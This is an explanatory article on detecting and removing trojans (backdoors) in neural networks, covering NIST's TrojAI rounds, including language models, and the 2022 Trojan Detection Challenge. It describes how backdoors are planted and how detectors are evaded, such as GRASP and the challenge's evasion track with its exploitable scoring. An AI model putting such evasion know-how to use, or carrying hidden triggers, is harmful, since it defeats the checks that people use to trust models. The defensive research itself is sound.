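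The leaderboard had shown ROC-AUC alongside cross-entropy from early on, and from the third round it also showed the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true answer (0 or 1), so the penalty for any one mistake is at most 1. The later switch to ROC-AUC as the main measure suited a research programme whose main question was whether a method could tell the two kinds of network apart. NIST's *Results* warns that the scores apply only to the data set on which a detector ran.

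### Removing a trojan

In two rounds in 2024, one on image classifiers and one on language models, the teams had to make a network safe instead of judging whether it had a trojan. NIST gave each entry a network without revealing whether it had one, then tested the treated network on ordinary inputs and on inputs with the trigger. Some methods changed the weights. Others left the network unchanged and screened or altered its inputs, and NIST ran those steps as part of the test.

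The score, called Fidelity, multiplies the fractional fall in attack success rate (ASR) by the fraction of clean accuracy that the network keeps:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before.

If a method cuts the attack success rate from 95% to 19%, the first factor is 0.76/0.95 = 0.8. If accuracy on ordinary inputs drops from 90% to 81%, the second factor is 0.81/0.90 = 0.9, and Fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Because of the second factor, a method that removes the trojan but ruins the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs gets a low score.

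A clean network has no attack to suppress, so the first factor is set to 1 and the score is the accuracy kept. A method that does nothing therefore scores 0 on every trojaned network and 1 on every clean one. If half of the test networks are clean, its average score is 0.5.

### Images were easier than language

For the image round, the teams had 287 public networks (NIST's data record lists 288), and NIST tested their methods on 24 hidden ones. The best result that Reese and colleagues report came from SRI International. Its method used a second network to compare the suspect network's internal activity on a new image with its activity on 300 reference images. One version rejected suspicious images and scored 0.79. A better version corrected the internal activity so that the suspect network gave the right answer. Reese and colleagues give its score as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another.

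The lower figure fits their other numbers. After treatment, the trigger still worked on 7% of images, and accuracy on ordinary images was 96% for trojaned networks and 98% for clean ones. If half of the hidden networks were clean and the trojans had worked almost every time before treatment, the average would be about 0.94. On the same assumptions, a simple weight-pruning method scored 0.52, hardly better than doing nothing.

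SRI trained its correction network on 288 labelled networks from an earlier TrojAI round, half of them with patch triggers. Few defenders would have a similar collection for their own kind of network. In a separate experiment, the attack success rate after correction rose from 18% to 29% when the reference images came from a different domain. The method also leaves the trojan in the weights, so anyone who runs the network without the correction is still exposed.

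Other teams did change the weights. Peraton and Indiana University developed SEAM, which first retrains a network on clean images with random labels, so that it forgets both its task and its trojan. SEAM then teaches it the task again with a small number of correctly labelled examples. Reese told SIGNAL Media, the magazine of the defence association AFCEA, that distillation, in which a smaller network learns from a larger one, was "a pretty reliable mitigation to remove some of the triggers".

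The language-model round was much harder. NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* describes two training models, one clean and one trojaned, and 21 hidden test models. The builders fine-tuned them from public models by Meta (8 billion parameters) and Google (2 billion), and aimed for attack success rates of about 50%, 80% and 95%. Each entry had one hour per model and had no access to the test prompts. NIST used the MMLU score instead of accuracy.

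| Entry | Attack success rate after treatment | MMLU after treatment | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Fidelity | 66% | 0.578 | 0.520 |
| Second-highest Fidelity | 59% | 0.523 | 0.507 |
| NIST's example entry | 76% | 0.591 | 0.455 |
| Lowest attack success rate | 41% | 0.251 | 0.298 |

These scores come from the leaderboard in late December 2024. Its averages imply that 12 of the 21 test models were trojaned and nine were clean, so an entry that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43. The best entry scored only 0.09 higher, and the trigger still worked about two-thirds of the time. The entry that suppressed the trojans most also reduced the models' MMLU accuracy to chance.

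The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), a later removal contest, reported a winning score of 90.98 out of 100. This score cannot be compared directly with TrojAI's 0.52 because it is the geometric mean of usefulness and backdoor removal, whereas TrojAI's Fidelity is their product. For example, factors of 0.8 and 0.9 give a geometric mean of 0.85 but a product of 0.72.

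## The two detection methods that the TrojAI rounds favoured

Most of the successful detectors in the TrojAI rounds used one of two methods. Weight analysis detects trojans from the network's parameters alone, without running it. Trigger inversion runs the network many times while searching for an input change that makes it behave as if trojaned. Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the more successful method, especially once the models became large, but it needs far more computation.

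### Statistics from the weights

Poisoned training changes a network's weights, because some of them must detect the trigger and override the normal output. Researchers at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) looked for these changes by computing summary statistics for each layer, such as the smallest and largest weight, the mean, the standard deviation and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).

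If a layer has four weights, 0.1, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.0, their mean is 0 and their L2 norm is 0.24. If an attacker changes the last weight to 2.0, the maximum rises from 0.1 to 2.0, the mean to 0.5 and the norm to 2.01. Poisoning usually spreads smaller changes over many weights, so a detector has to combine many such statistics.

The ICSI team also used singular values. Any matrix of weights X can be factored as X = UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect and the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies its input in each of its main directions. The weights of a layer in an image classifier usually form a four-dimensional array, so the team had to flatten them into a matrix, and different ways of flattening give different singular values.

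They computed the statistics either for a whole layer or separately for each channel within it. Whole-layer statistics give a shorter list, but per-channel statistics often separated clean from trojaned networks better. They then used the lists from networks labelled clean or trojaned to train standard classifiers such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

Once trained, such a detector is usually fast. It took about ten minutes to process all the networks in the PDF round, but about 34 hours in one object-detection round, where the team computed eigenvalues for many large tensors. It sometimes made very confident mistakes. In the network-traffic round its ROC-AUC of 0.72 was well above chance, but its cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than the 0.693 that a detector gets by always outputting 0.5.

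### Why neurons can change places

Individual weights are difficult for a classifier to compare across networks because the neurons in a layer have no natural order. Suppose a layer has two neurons, each of which multiplies the input by its incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and then multiplies by its outgoing weight. The first neuron has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2, and the second has −1 and 5. For an input of 1, the first neuron contributes 3 × 2 = 6 and the second contributes 0, so the output is 6 whichever neuron is listed first.

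Swapping the two neurons, each with both of its weights, leaves the output at 6 for this input and doesn't change it for any other. But the incoming weights are now (−1, 3) instead of (3, −1). A classifier that compares the first weight of each network would measure a large difference between two networks that behave identically. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders, and an attacker can shuffle them without changing the network's behaviour.

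The ICSI statistics mostly do not depend on the order of a layer's weights. Reordering the weights does not change their maximum, mean or norm, and reordering the rows or columns of a matrix does not change its singular values.

Another solution is to sort each tensor's weights from smallest to largest. Both versions of the layer above then have the incoming weights (−1, 3). After sorting, a given position holds the weight of the same rank in every network, so a classifier can compare networks position by position. However, sorting discards the information about which neurons each weight connects.

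SRI International built classifiers whose own structure ignores the order of their inputs. A general function of three inputs has 13 coefficients up to second order: one constant, three for the single inputs and nine for the products of two inputs. If the output must be the same for every ordering of the inputs, only four remain:

f(x) = a + b Σxᵢ + (c₀ − c₁) Σxᵢ² + c₁ (Σxᵢ)².

The number stays at four for any larger number of inputs, so the classifier has much less to learn. SRI used layers based on this idea to process raw weight matrices and reached a ROC-AUC of 0.80 in the PDF round, compared with 0.67 for a version that took histograms of the weights as input. The raw-weight version's intermediate results for ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights did not fit on a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory, and SRI tried it only on the small PDF classifiers.

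### A linear classifier for networks

The simplest weight-based detector treats a network as one long list of numbers, θ, and estimates the probability that it is trojaned as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·θ + b)).

Here w holds one coefficient for each of the network's weights, and b is a constant. This is logistic regression, trained by choosing w and b so that p is high for the trojaned networks in the training set and low for the clean ones. The classifier is linear because w·θ is a weighted sum.

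The list may contain millions of weights, and a TrojAI training set contained at most a few thousand networks, so some weights will separate clean networks from trojaned ones by chance. Suppose a training set has ten clean and ten trojaned networks, and a certain weight has nothing to do with the trojan. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten networks out of twenty, so the probability that this weight is higher in all the trojaned networks than in all the clean ones, or lower in all of them, is 2 in 184,756. Among ten million such weights, about 108 would separate the groups perfectly.

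The researchers therefore reduced the list of weights before training the final classifier. They trained a classifier on each tensor alone and kept the 25 tensors whose classifiers did best on held-out networks. Within these tensors, they ranked each weight by |AUC − 0.5|, the distance of its ROC-AUC from chance, and kept the top 1,000. A weight with a ROC-AUC of 0.2 is as useful as one with 0.8, because the classifier can give it a negative coefficient. When they knew which public model a network came from, they also subtracted that model's weights from the network's.

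Whether sorting helped depended on how the networks were initialized. The researchers compared sorted and unsorted versions on networks from Round 11 of TrojAI, an image-classification round, and from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, an academic contest whose winners also analysed the weights. The TrojAI networks had mostly started from pre-trained models, and the Challenge networks from random weights.

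| Networks | ROC-AUC unsorted | ROC-AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge: handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Challenge: photographs, 10 classes | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Challenge: photographs, 100 classes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Challenge: German traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI Round 11: MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI Round 11: ResNet | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI Round 11: Vision Transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

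Copies of one pre-trained model keep their neurons in roughly the same order, so the position of a weight carries information that sorting destroys. Networks trained from random weights have no shared order, so sorting doesn't lose this information. A defender has to know which case applies, or try both sorted and unsorted weights on labelled examples. For the Challenge networks, the researchers tested each classifier on 25 held-out networks at a time and averaged over several trials, so the smaller differences in the table may not mean much.

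### Where weight analysis weakens

The ICSI team found that detection accuracy fell as models grew, even when the data set and trigger type stayed the same. An attacker can spread a change over more weights in a larger network, so each weight changes less. To raise an output by 10 units, an attacker has to add about 1 to each of ten weights, but only 0.001 to each of 10,000 weights (if the inputs all equal 1). A change that small doesn't stand out from the normal differences between networks.

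Network size affects trojan detection most when the main task is easy. A network that needs all its capacity for its main task has little room for a trojan, so the planted behaviour tends to stand out. Trojans spread through unused capacity are much harder to detect, and *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) suggests that they may be fundamentally hard to find by weight analysis.

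Other factors could explain part of the decline. A larger model has more weights to measure, so the classifier needs more training networks to avoid fitting chance patterns. Trojans may also leave a clearer trace in image classifiers with a ResNet-style architecture than in those with a VGG-style one.

Results from the two object-detection rounds also suggest that size is not the whole explanation. The linear classifier scored 0.96 in Round 10 but 0.52 in Round 13, about the same as guessing. Round 10 had 144 training networks from two architectures and one data set. Round 13 had 121 from three architectures and several data sets, or about 40 per architecture.

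### Searching for the smallest trigger

Trigger inversion starts from a different observation. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), described a trojan as a shortcut into one class. In a clean network, it takes a substantial change to make every image come out as, say, a speed-limit sign. In a network with a yellow-square trojan, pasting on the yellow square is enough. If δᵢ is the smallest change that sends all inputs to class i, t is the attacker's target class and |T| is the size of the trigger, then

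δₜ ≤ |T| ≪ δᵢ for every other class i.

The detector therefore looks for a class that is unusually cheap to reach. Wang and colleagues describe a candidate trigger with a pattern Δ, which gives the colours, and a mask m, which gives the trigger's position and opacity. Adding it to an image x changes each pixel to

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ.

A pixel keeps its original value where m is 0 and takes the pattern's value where m is 1. A pixel of brightness 100 with a mask value of 0.9 and a pattern value of 250 becomes 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 250 = 235.

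For each class i, the detector then solves

minimise, over m and Δ, the sum over x of L(f(x′), i) + λ‖m‖₁,

where x runs over a set of clean images, f is the network and L is the loss, which is low when the network assigns the altered image to class i. The term ‖m‖₁ adds up the mask's values and so measures how much of the image the trigger covers, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small triggers. Because the formula for x′ is smooth, the detector can start with an arbitrary mask and improve it step by step using the network's gradients. The user must supply some correctly labelled images, but no other networks.

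The search always returns a trigger for each class, including in a clean network, so a further test has to decide whether one of them is suspiciously small. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) sets out the test that Neural Cleanse uses. It takes the median of the trigger sizes, then the median distance from that median, which statisticians call the median absolute deviation (MAD). The anomaly index is

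index = |smallest size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

Suppose a network has five classes and the search finds triggers of size 55, 58, 12, 60 and 64. The median is 58. The distances from the median are 3, 0, 46, 2 and 6, and their median is 3. The index for the third class is 46 / (1.4826 × 3) = 10.3, so the detector reports a trojan that targets that class. If the third trigger had size 50, its distance would be 8 and its index 1.8, just below the threshold.

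*Towards A Critical Evaluation* gives a network with an index above 2 a more than 95% chance of being trojaned. That figure is too high because the test picks the smallest of several triggers. If the sizes in a clean network followed a bell curve, any given class would fall more than two standard deviations below the median about 2.3% of the time, but at least one of 25 classes would do so about 44% of the time. Real trigger sizes may not follow a bell curve, but the detector still has many chances to raise a false alarm on a network with many classes.

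The test also assumes that most classes are not targets. If an attacker makes three of the five classes easy to reach, the median becomes small and no class looks unusual.

### Faster searches and fewer false alarms

Neural Cleanse needs a separate search for each class. If the trigger works only on images of one class, as in some TrojAI networks, a search for a change that affects all images may miss it. The detector then has to try every pair of source and target class, which means 600 searches for a 25-class network instead of 25. Purdue University's K-Arm reduced the computation by working on one candidate at a time, chosen partly at random and partly by how small its trigger had become and how fast it was shrinking. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that searched every class in full. In one TrojAI network the true target's trigger was larger than many others until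 the fifth round of the search, so a method that had kept only the candidates with the smallest triggers early on would have missed it.

Object detection made the search even larger, because a network proposes many boxes and the trigger may affect any of them. Existing scanners took about 50 hours on average to scan one network in Round 10, where the limit was ten minutes. ODSCAN, also from Purdue, took a few hundred seconds by first optimising a trigger against all the boxes for a few steps and then continuing with the most promising ones.

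Several additions dealt with natural trojans and other false alarms. Ex-Ray, also from Purdue, compares a recovered trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. For example, a face classifier might have to distinguish two people who differ only in their noses. If a small patch makes the classifier mistake the first person for the second by changing the nose, Ex-Ray dismisses it, because it reproduces a real difference between the classes. If the patch works through features unrelated to that difference, Ex-Ray treats it as planted. Adding this check raised the accuracy of a scanner called ABS by 17% to 41% and of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

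SRI's TopoTrigger instead uses assumptions about what real triggers look like to guide its search. It penalises triggers made of scattered fragments, since a real patch is usually a single piece, and it generates several different candidates in case the first is wrong. A neural network then evaluates the candidates by their shape, their colour and how reliably they change the suspect model's output.

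These methods still assume that the trigger is small and consistent, which is not true of photo filters. FeatureRE searches for a consistent change in the network's internal activity instead of in the image, and UNICORN also searches for the transformation that the attacker may have used. Gradients lead the search to a trigger because a trojaned network's output changes only slowly near it. An attacker can hinder this with GRASP, a method developed by Indiana University researchers that trains the trojan so that the trigger is harder to approach by small steps. GRASP defeated gradient-based inversion without weakening the attack.

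### Inverting a word

A detector can't adjust a word gradually, as it can the brightness of a pixel. PICCOLO, the Purdue detector that came first in Rounds 6 and 7, gets around this by replacing each word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary were "film", "good" and "playfully", the list (0, 0, 1) would mean "playfully", and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) would be a mixture of all three. PICCOLO also rewrites the step that cuts text into tokens (the units a language model reads) as a series of matrix multiplications. The rewritten network produces the same outputs as the original on ordinary words but also accepts mixtures, so the detector can adjust the probabilities gradually.

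PICCOLO inserts an unknown word into sample sentences and adjusts the probabilities of the possible words until the network misclassifies the sentences. The words that end up with high probabilities are candidates for the trigger. They may not set off the trojan by themselves, because the trigger may be a phrase of unknown length and PICCOLO does not try to recover it exactly. It then checks whether the network is unusually sensitive to the presence of any of these words. A trojaned network has learned to react sharply to the few words in its trigger, whereas a clean network's output also depends on the rest of the sentence. The Purdue team tested PICCOLO on 3,839 networks, about half of them trojaned, which came from three TrojAI text rounds and two more advanced attacks in the research literature. It reached a ROC-AUC of around 0.9.

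A search over mixtures of words can end on a mixture that matches no real word. DBS, another Purdue method, controls this with a temperature T, which divides the scores before they become probabilities. If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.25 they are 0.98, 0.02 and almost 0, which is close to choosing a single word. Starting with a low temperature often traps the search on the wrong word, so DBS starts with a higher one and gradually lowers it. In one experiment, using the triggers DBS recovered to remove trojans reduced the attack success rate from 0.987 to 0.058.

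### What language models required

A detector that doesn't know which output the attacker wanted can try both answers of a sentiment classifier, but a language model has too many possible responses to try them all. Weight analysis was also limited in the *llm-pretrain-apr2024* round. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that both training models contained trojans, so a classifier had no clean example to learn from.

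Purdue's BAIT searches for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. A language model trained to produce a fixed sentence learns to predict each word from the words before it, and this association remains when the trigger is absent. In one of Purdue's tests, the planted response was "Michael! He is the best!" Given the first word after an ordinary prompt, a trojaned model tends to continue with the rest regardless of the prompt's topic, while a clean model's continuation depends much more on the prompt.

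BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible start of a planted response. For each one, it averages the model's predictions over a set of ordinary prompts, adds the most likely next token and repeats. If the tokens remain highly probable throughout, the sequence is probably a planted response. With few prompts the correct token may not rank first, so BAIT keeps several candidates at each uncertain step. On 125 language models, including three that the researchers had trojaned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five existing search methods that the researchers adapted.

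SRI also used this weakness, through a memorisation score that compares the probability of a passage's ending after its beginning with the probability of that ending in general. If a model gives an ending a probability of 0.9 after one phrase and 0.001 otherwise, the ratio is 900, which suggests that the model has memorised the pair.

Both methods scored 1.00 in the April 2024 round. The six clean and six trojaned test models formed 36 clean-trojaned pairs, so ranking one pair wrongly would have lowered the score to 0.97. Guessing would rank every trojaned model above every clean one only 1 time in 924. The scores are therefore unlikely to be luck, but they show only that the detectors can find trojans with fixed responses. BAIT would have no single sentence to recover from a model that advertises a different made-up product each time. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as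 an unsolved security challenge because attackers could also use abstract ideas or the course of a conversation as triggers.

### Probes trained with the triggers known

The test teams also studied whether a trojan, when triggered, leaves a recognisable sign in a language model's internal activity. They used the first 40 of the 209 models the builders trained for the April 2024 round, including some left out of the official collection.

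For each trojan, the researchers prepared prompts with and without the trigger and recorded the model's activity after each layer as it read the last token of the prompt. They then subtracted the average activity on all the other prompts from the average activity on prompts that set off the trojan. The difference is a direction d in the space of possible activity. The probe scores a new prompt with activity h by computing d·h, which is high if h resembles the activity during an attack. It is called a linear probe because the score is a weighted sum of the values in h.

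The best probe for each trojan had a median ROC-AUC of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935. The median is higher because the trojans fell into two groups, depending on where the builders had placed the attacker's response in the training examples. The best probes averaged 0.998 when the response came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come at any later point. A likely reason is that in the first case the model is already preparing to output the response when it processes the end of the trigger.

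Probe scores barely changed after the fourth layer, so the sign of a trojan appears early in the network. Across all the trojans, the scores rose with attack success rate, but much of this pattern came from where the response was placed. Among trojans whose response could appear anywhere, the correlation was weakly negative (−0.197).

The researchers trained these probes using known triggers, which a buyer would not have. The probes also classify prompts rather than models, so a high score means that someone who already knows the trojan can recognise its use. It doesn't measure how well a detector would find an unknown trojan. The researchers chose which layer to report by its score on the test prompts, which makes the results look slightly better than if they had chosen the layer in advance.

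### Scores by round

The table shows the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list under each of the two main methods. A dash means they list none.

| Round | Task | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Image classification | – | 0.91–0.93 |
| 5–8 | Text tasks | – | 0.92–0.95 |
| 9 | Three text tasks combined | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.86 |
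| 12 | PDF malware | 0.99 | – |
| 13 | Object detection, more varied | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14 | LavaWorld agents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | – |
| 16 | LavaWorld agents, random lava | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 18 | Network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 19 | Large language models | – | 1.00 |

Weight analysis did better in Round 11 and inversion did better in Round 13. Both did poorly on network traffic, even though the cybersecurity networks were on average the smallest in the collection, so trojans are not always easy to detect in small networks. The scores come from several teams' results, and differences of one or two hundredths mean little.

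The inversion column also includes a method that does not reconstruct a trigger. For the LavaWorld agents, SRI measured how small changes in an agent's view affected its choice of action and its estimate of future reward, then trained a classifier on these sensitivities. In this analysis, a clean agent showed a strong aversion to lava, but a trojaned one did not.

### What each method needs from a collection

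A weight classifier learns to recognise trojans only from labelled examples, so it needs many networks that resemble the suspect one in architecture, task and perhaps training settings. For a buyer with one unfamiliar network, making these examples may take far more work than inspecting the network.

Neural Cleanse can run on a single network, because it compares that network's classes with one another. Its developers still need a collection to choose thresholds, measure false alarms and find which triggers its search misses. A detector with a learned stage needs a larger collection, because that stage has to be trained on it. TopoTrigger's accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in training networks, so doubling the training set would add only about 3%.

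The programme tried several ways to train detectors with less data. In an experiment on small clothing-image classifiers, the sorted linear classifier reached a ROC-AUC above 0.95 with only 20 training networks. It also scored up to 0.99 when the triggers in the training and test networks differed. But the researchers built all these networks themselves, with only three or five layers each, so the task was much easier than a TrojAI round with several architectures.

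Researchers at the University of California San Diego developed a weight-based test that doesn't need a set of example networks to train on. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each class. Training a network to assign every image with the trigger to one class tends to produce large positive weights in that class's row. The researchers add up each row and apply Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the full range. For row sums of 4.1, 4.3, 4.6, 4.8 and 9.0, the gap is 4.2 and the range is 4.9, so Q = 0.86. This exceeds 0.71, the usual cut-off for five values at 95% confidence, so the last class would count as an outlier.

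The test works only for trojans that affect inputs of every class, and only if the values entering the last layer are never negative, as is the case in most common architectures. How much the rows vary in clean networks also depends on the architecture, so the researchers recommend setting the threshold on a large labelled collection when one is available.

Some detectors also worked on new networks without further training. SRI's sensitivity method scored 0.99 on the first LavaWorld round and, without tuning, 0.98 on the version with randomly placed lava. The organisers revised the April 2024 language-model round while it was running. Purdue had developed BAIT on the original version, and it scored 1.00 on the revised one on the first attempt.

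Researchers at Peraton and Indiana proposed combining the two methods, with weight analysis as a quick screen and inversion as a check on the networks it flags. Inversion can also supply the trigger as evidence, whereas a weight classifier returns only a probability. If the screen performed like the detector in the earlier example, which raised 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones among 1,000 networks, inversion would have to examine only those 116 networks, but it would never examine the two trojaned networks that the screen missed.

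## The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

Most TrojAI rounds tested whether detectors could find the traces that ordinary poisoned training leaves in a network. In 2022, academic researchers including Mantas Mazeika of the University of Illinois and Dan Hendrycks of Berkeley ran a competition on evasive trojans, which attackers train to be hard to detect. They asked on the competition's website, Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), "How hard is it to detect hidden functionality that is trying to stay hidden?"

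In *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, their paper on the results, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) note that earlier detectors often exceeded a ROC-AUC of 0.9 on existing attacks. But they also cite theoretical work suggesting that an attacker could design trojans that are much harder to find. Several winning entrants are co-authors of the paper.

The competition was part of the 2022 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and ran from July to early November. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, funded the $50,000 prize pool. Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 submitted a total of 1,210 entries. The organisers also hoped that learning to find hidden behaviour in small networks would lay some groundwork for finding it in future AI systems, since they regarded trojans as the closest present-day analogue of the treacherous turn.

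### Eight thousand small networks

The organisers trained 8,000 networks, which take up more than 60 GB. That is about 7.5 MB each, a twentieth of the size of the average TrojAI image classifier.

| Part of the competition | Networks | Trojaned | Training / validation / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Target label | 2,000 | 2,000 | 500 / 500 / 1,000 |
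| Trigger location | 2,000 | 2,000 | 500 / 500 / 1,000 |
| Final round | 1,000 | 500 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

In the first three parts, a quarter of the networks classified handwritten digits (the MNIST data set), a quarter classified German traffic signs (GTSRB), and the rest classified small photographs into 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The digit classifiers were five-layer convolutional networks, the photograph classifiers were Wide Residual Networks, and the sign classifiers were Vision Transformers. All the final-round networks classified digits.

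Some triggers were small patches of random pixels, each with its own size and position. Others were faint random patterns spread over the whole image. Every trojan made its network classify triggered images from any class as one target class.

The organisers modified these standard attacks in two ways. They made the trojaned networks resemble clean ones more closely, and they taught each network to ignore patterns other than its own trigger. The second change matters because an ordinary trojan often responds to anything that looks roughly like its trigger, and a detector can exploit this. Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks*, the page that sets out the tasks, describes such a detector. It pastes random triggers onto many images, averages the network's predictions and computes the entropy of the average,

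H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the average probability of class i. A clean digit classifier that spreads its answers evenly over ten classes has an entropy of 2.30. If random patches often set off a trojan, so that the target class gets 55% and each of the other nine gets 5%, the entropy drops to 1.68. Low entropy therefore counts as a sign of a trojan, and a network that reacts only to its exact trigger doesn't show it.

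### The tasks and the rules

In the detection track, teams estimated whether each network contained a trojan, and the organisers scored them by ROC-AUC. Two other tracks also supplied networks, all of them trojaned. Teams had to name the target class in one and mark the trigger's position in the image in the other. In the fourth track, teams had to plant trojans that detectors would miss.

Entrants downloaded the test networks, ran their detectors on their own computers and uploaded their answers. NIST had rejected this arrangement for TrojAI because teams could intervene manually. The organisers set limits instead. According to the Challenge's *FAQ*, a team could submit five times a day on the validation networks but only five times in total on the test networks, and winners had to hand over their methods, code and models. The organisers also barred entrants from training additional networks,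 because this would have favoured teams with more computing power. They trusted teams to comply and checked the winners' code.

### Results against the baselines

The organisers compared the entries with three known detectors. Neural Cleanse, the trigger-inversion method, looks for a class with an unusually small trigger. ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) changes the activity of individual neurons and looks for any that affect the output abnormally. MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection) runs every network on the same few query inputs and joins the outputs into one list, which a small classifier uses to predict whether the network is trojaned. Training adjusts the queries and the classifier together to make the lists from clean and trojaned networks as easy to tell apart as possible. This requires a labelled set of networks, but MNTD does not examine their weights.

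| Task | Measure | Best entry | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | ROC-AUC | 0.9998 (Exness) | 0.737 (Neural Cleanse) |
| Target label | Accuracy | 98.6% (HRI) | 55.7% (Neural Cleanse) |
| Trigger location | Overlap | 28.4% (HRI) | 6.6% (Neural Cleanse) |
| Final round | ROC-AUC | 1.00 (Di Tang and IUB) | 0.603 (Neural Cleanse) |

The detection test set had 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks, which form 250,000 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network. The winning team, from the trading company Exness, ranked about 50 of these pairs wrongly, whereas Neural Cleanse got nearly 66,000 wrong. QCRI and HRI came second and third, with AUROCs of 0.9996 and 0.995.

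Even the weakest baseline, MNTD, identified the target label 28.6% of the time. Random guessing would have been right less than 6% of the time, because some of the networks had 100 classes.

Locating the trigger was much harder. Each prediction was scored by dividing the number of pixels it shared with the true trigger area by the number that the two areas covered together. If the trigger is a 6 × 6 patch and a team predicts a patch of the same size two pixels too far right and two too low, the areas share 16 pixels and together cover 56. The score is then 28.6%, about the winner's average, so the best predictions tended to overlap the trigger without matching its outline. Poisoned training can also give a network unintended triggers, so a wrong answer may still be a working trigger. Mazeika and colleagues thought that this had little effect here, because they had trained the networks to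 ignore other patterns.

Trigger inversion remained useful for these two tasks. The PurdueRutgers team came second in both by combining K-Arm, which works on one promising candidate at a time, with PixelBackdoor, another inversion method. HRI and Exness also used inversion for part of their work.

The size of the improvement depends on how good the baselines were, and one entrant asked on the competition's forum whether MNTD was really state of the art. Mazeika (2022), in *Primary Round Concluded*, replied that the organisers had written their own version of Neural Cleanse and adapted ABS to the competition's networks, but had not yet asked the original developers to check either one. Both methods had come within about 0.10 of MNTD in early trials, so he considered them state of the art. Later results showed a similar gap, but the original developers might have tuned their methods better.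 The baselines were also tested on trojans that the organisers had made specifically to weaken detectors of this kind.

### The evasion track and its scoring flaw

In the fourth track, each team received 200 specifications, each with a trigger and a target class, and trained 200 digit classifiers to match. The average attack success rate had to reach 97%, so teams could not hide a trojan by making it too weak to work. The organisers kept this track to small networks partly for safety reasons.

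The competition's server ran MNTD, the entropy-based detector and a detector based on the networks' accuracy on each submission. The server trained MNTD on the submitted networks themselves, alongside clean ones, which is an advantage a buyer would rarely have. It trained on four-fifths of the networks, tested on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every network had been tested. A submission's score was the highest ROC-AUC among the three detectors, and the lowest score won.

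| Trojans | Highest ROC-AUC among the three detectors |
|---|---|
| Standard attacks | 0.941 |
| The organisers' own evasive trojans | 0.739 |
| HRI | 0.542 |
| NJUST | 0.526 |
| Di Tang | 0.493 |

The three winning teams all scored close to chance. With 200 trojaned and 200 clean networks, a ROC-AUC near 0.5 varies by about 0.03 from sample to sample, so this variation alone could explain the order of the top two.

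Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this measure. A ROC-AUC well below 0.5 is as informative as one well above it, because one can reverse the detector's scores. Suppose the three detectors score 0.49, 0.40 and 0.30 on a submission. The official score is 0.49, which looks like chance, but reversing the third detector's scores gives 0.70. Entrants therefore gained by pushing the two fixed detectors below 0.5. The organisers could have avoided this by counting the larger of the ROC-AUC and one minus the ROC-AUC for each detector.

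Mazeika and colleagues report that the winning trojans still beat the organisers' own after allowing for this, but give no corrected scores. The claim that the winning trojans reduced detection to chance is therefore safe only for MNTD. That result is the more striking one, because MNTD had been trained on the same trojans it failed to detect, and the organisers knew of no earlier case of trojans completely evading it under these conditions.

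### Reading the weights directly

The Exness team used a simpler method than MNTD. It computed a few summary statistics of the weights in each layer of a network, combined them into one list and trained simple regression models on the lists. If a digit classifier has ten arrays of weights and a team computes six statistics for each, it can describe the network with 60 numbers instead of every individual weight, and 250 labelled digit classifiers are enough to learn from. The ICSI researchers in TrojAI had reduced networks to statistics in much the same way.

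This approach worked well on the digit and photograph classifiers. Most winning teams, including Exness, used different methods for different kinds of network. In Exness' *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022), Pavel Pleskov, one of the team's three members, recalled that they had come up with three solutions to the detection task, the second and third after rivals had begun to catch up. The team ran all its experiments on a computer that Pleskov had built and kept on his balcony.

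The team from Indiana University Bloomington (IUB) trained a deep time-series classifier on the networks' weights. Such models are normally applied to measurements taken over time, such as a heart trace. They can usually recognise a short pattern wherever it occurs in a sequence, which may be why the arbitrary order of the neurons did not stop the classifier from working.

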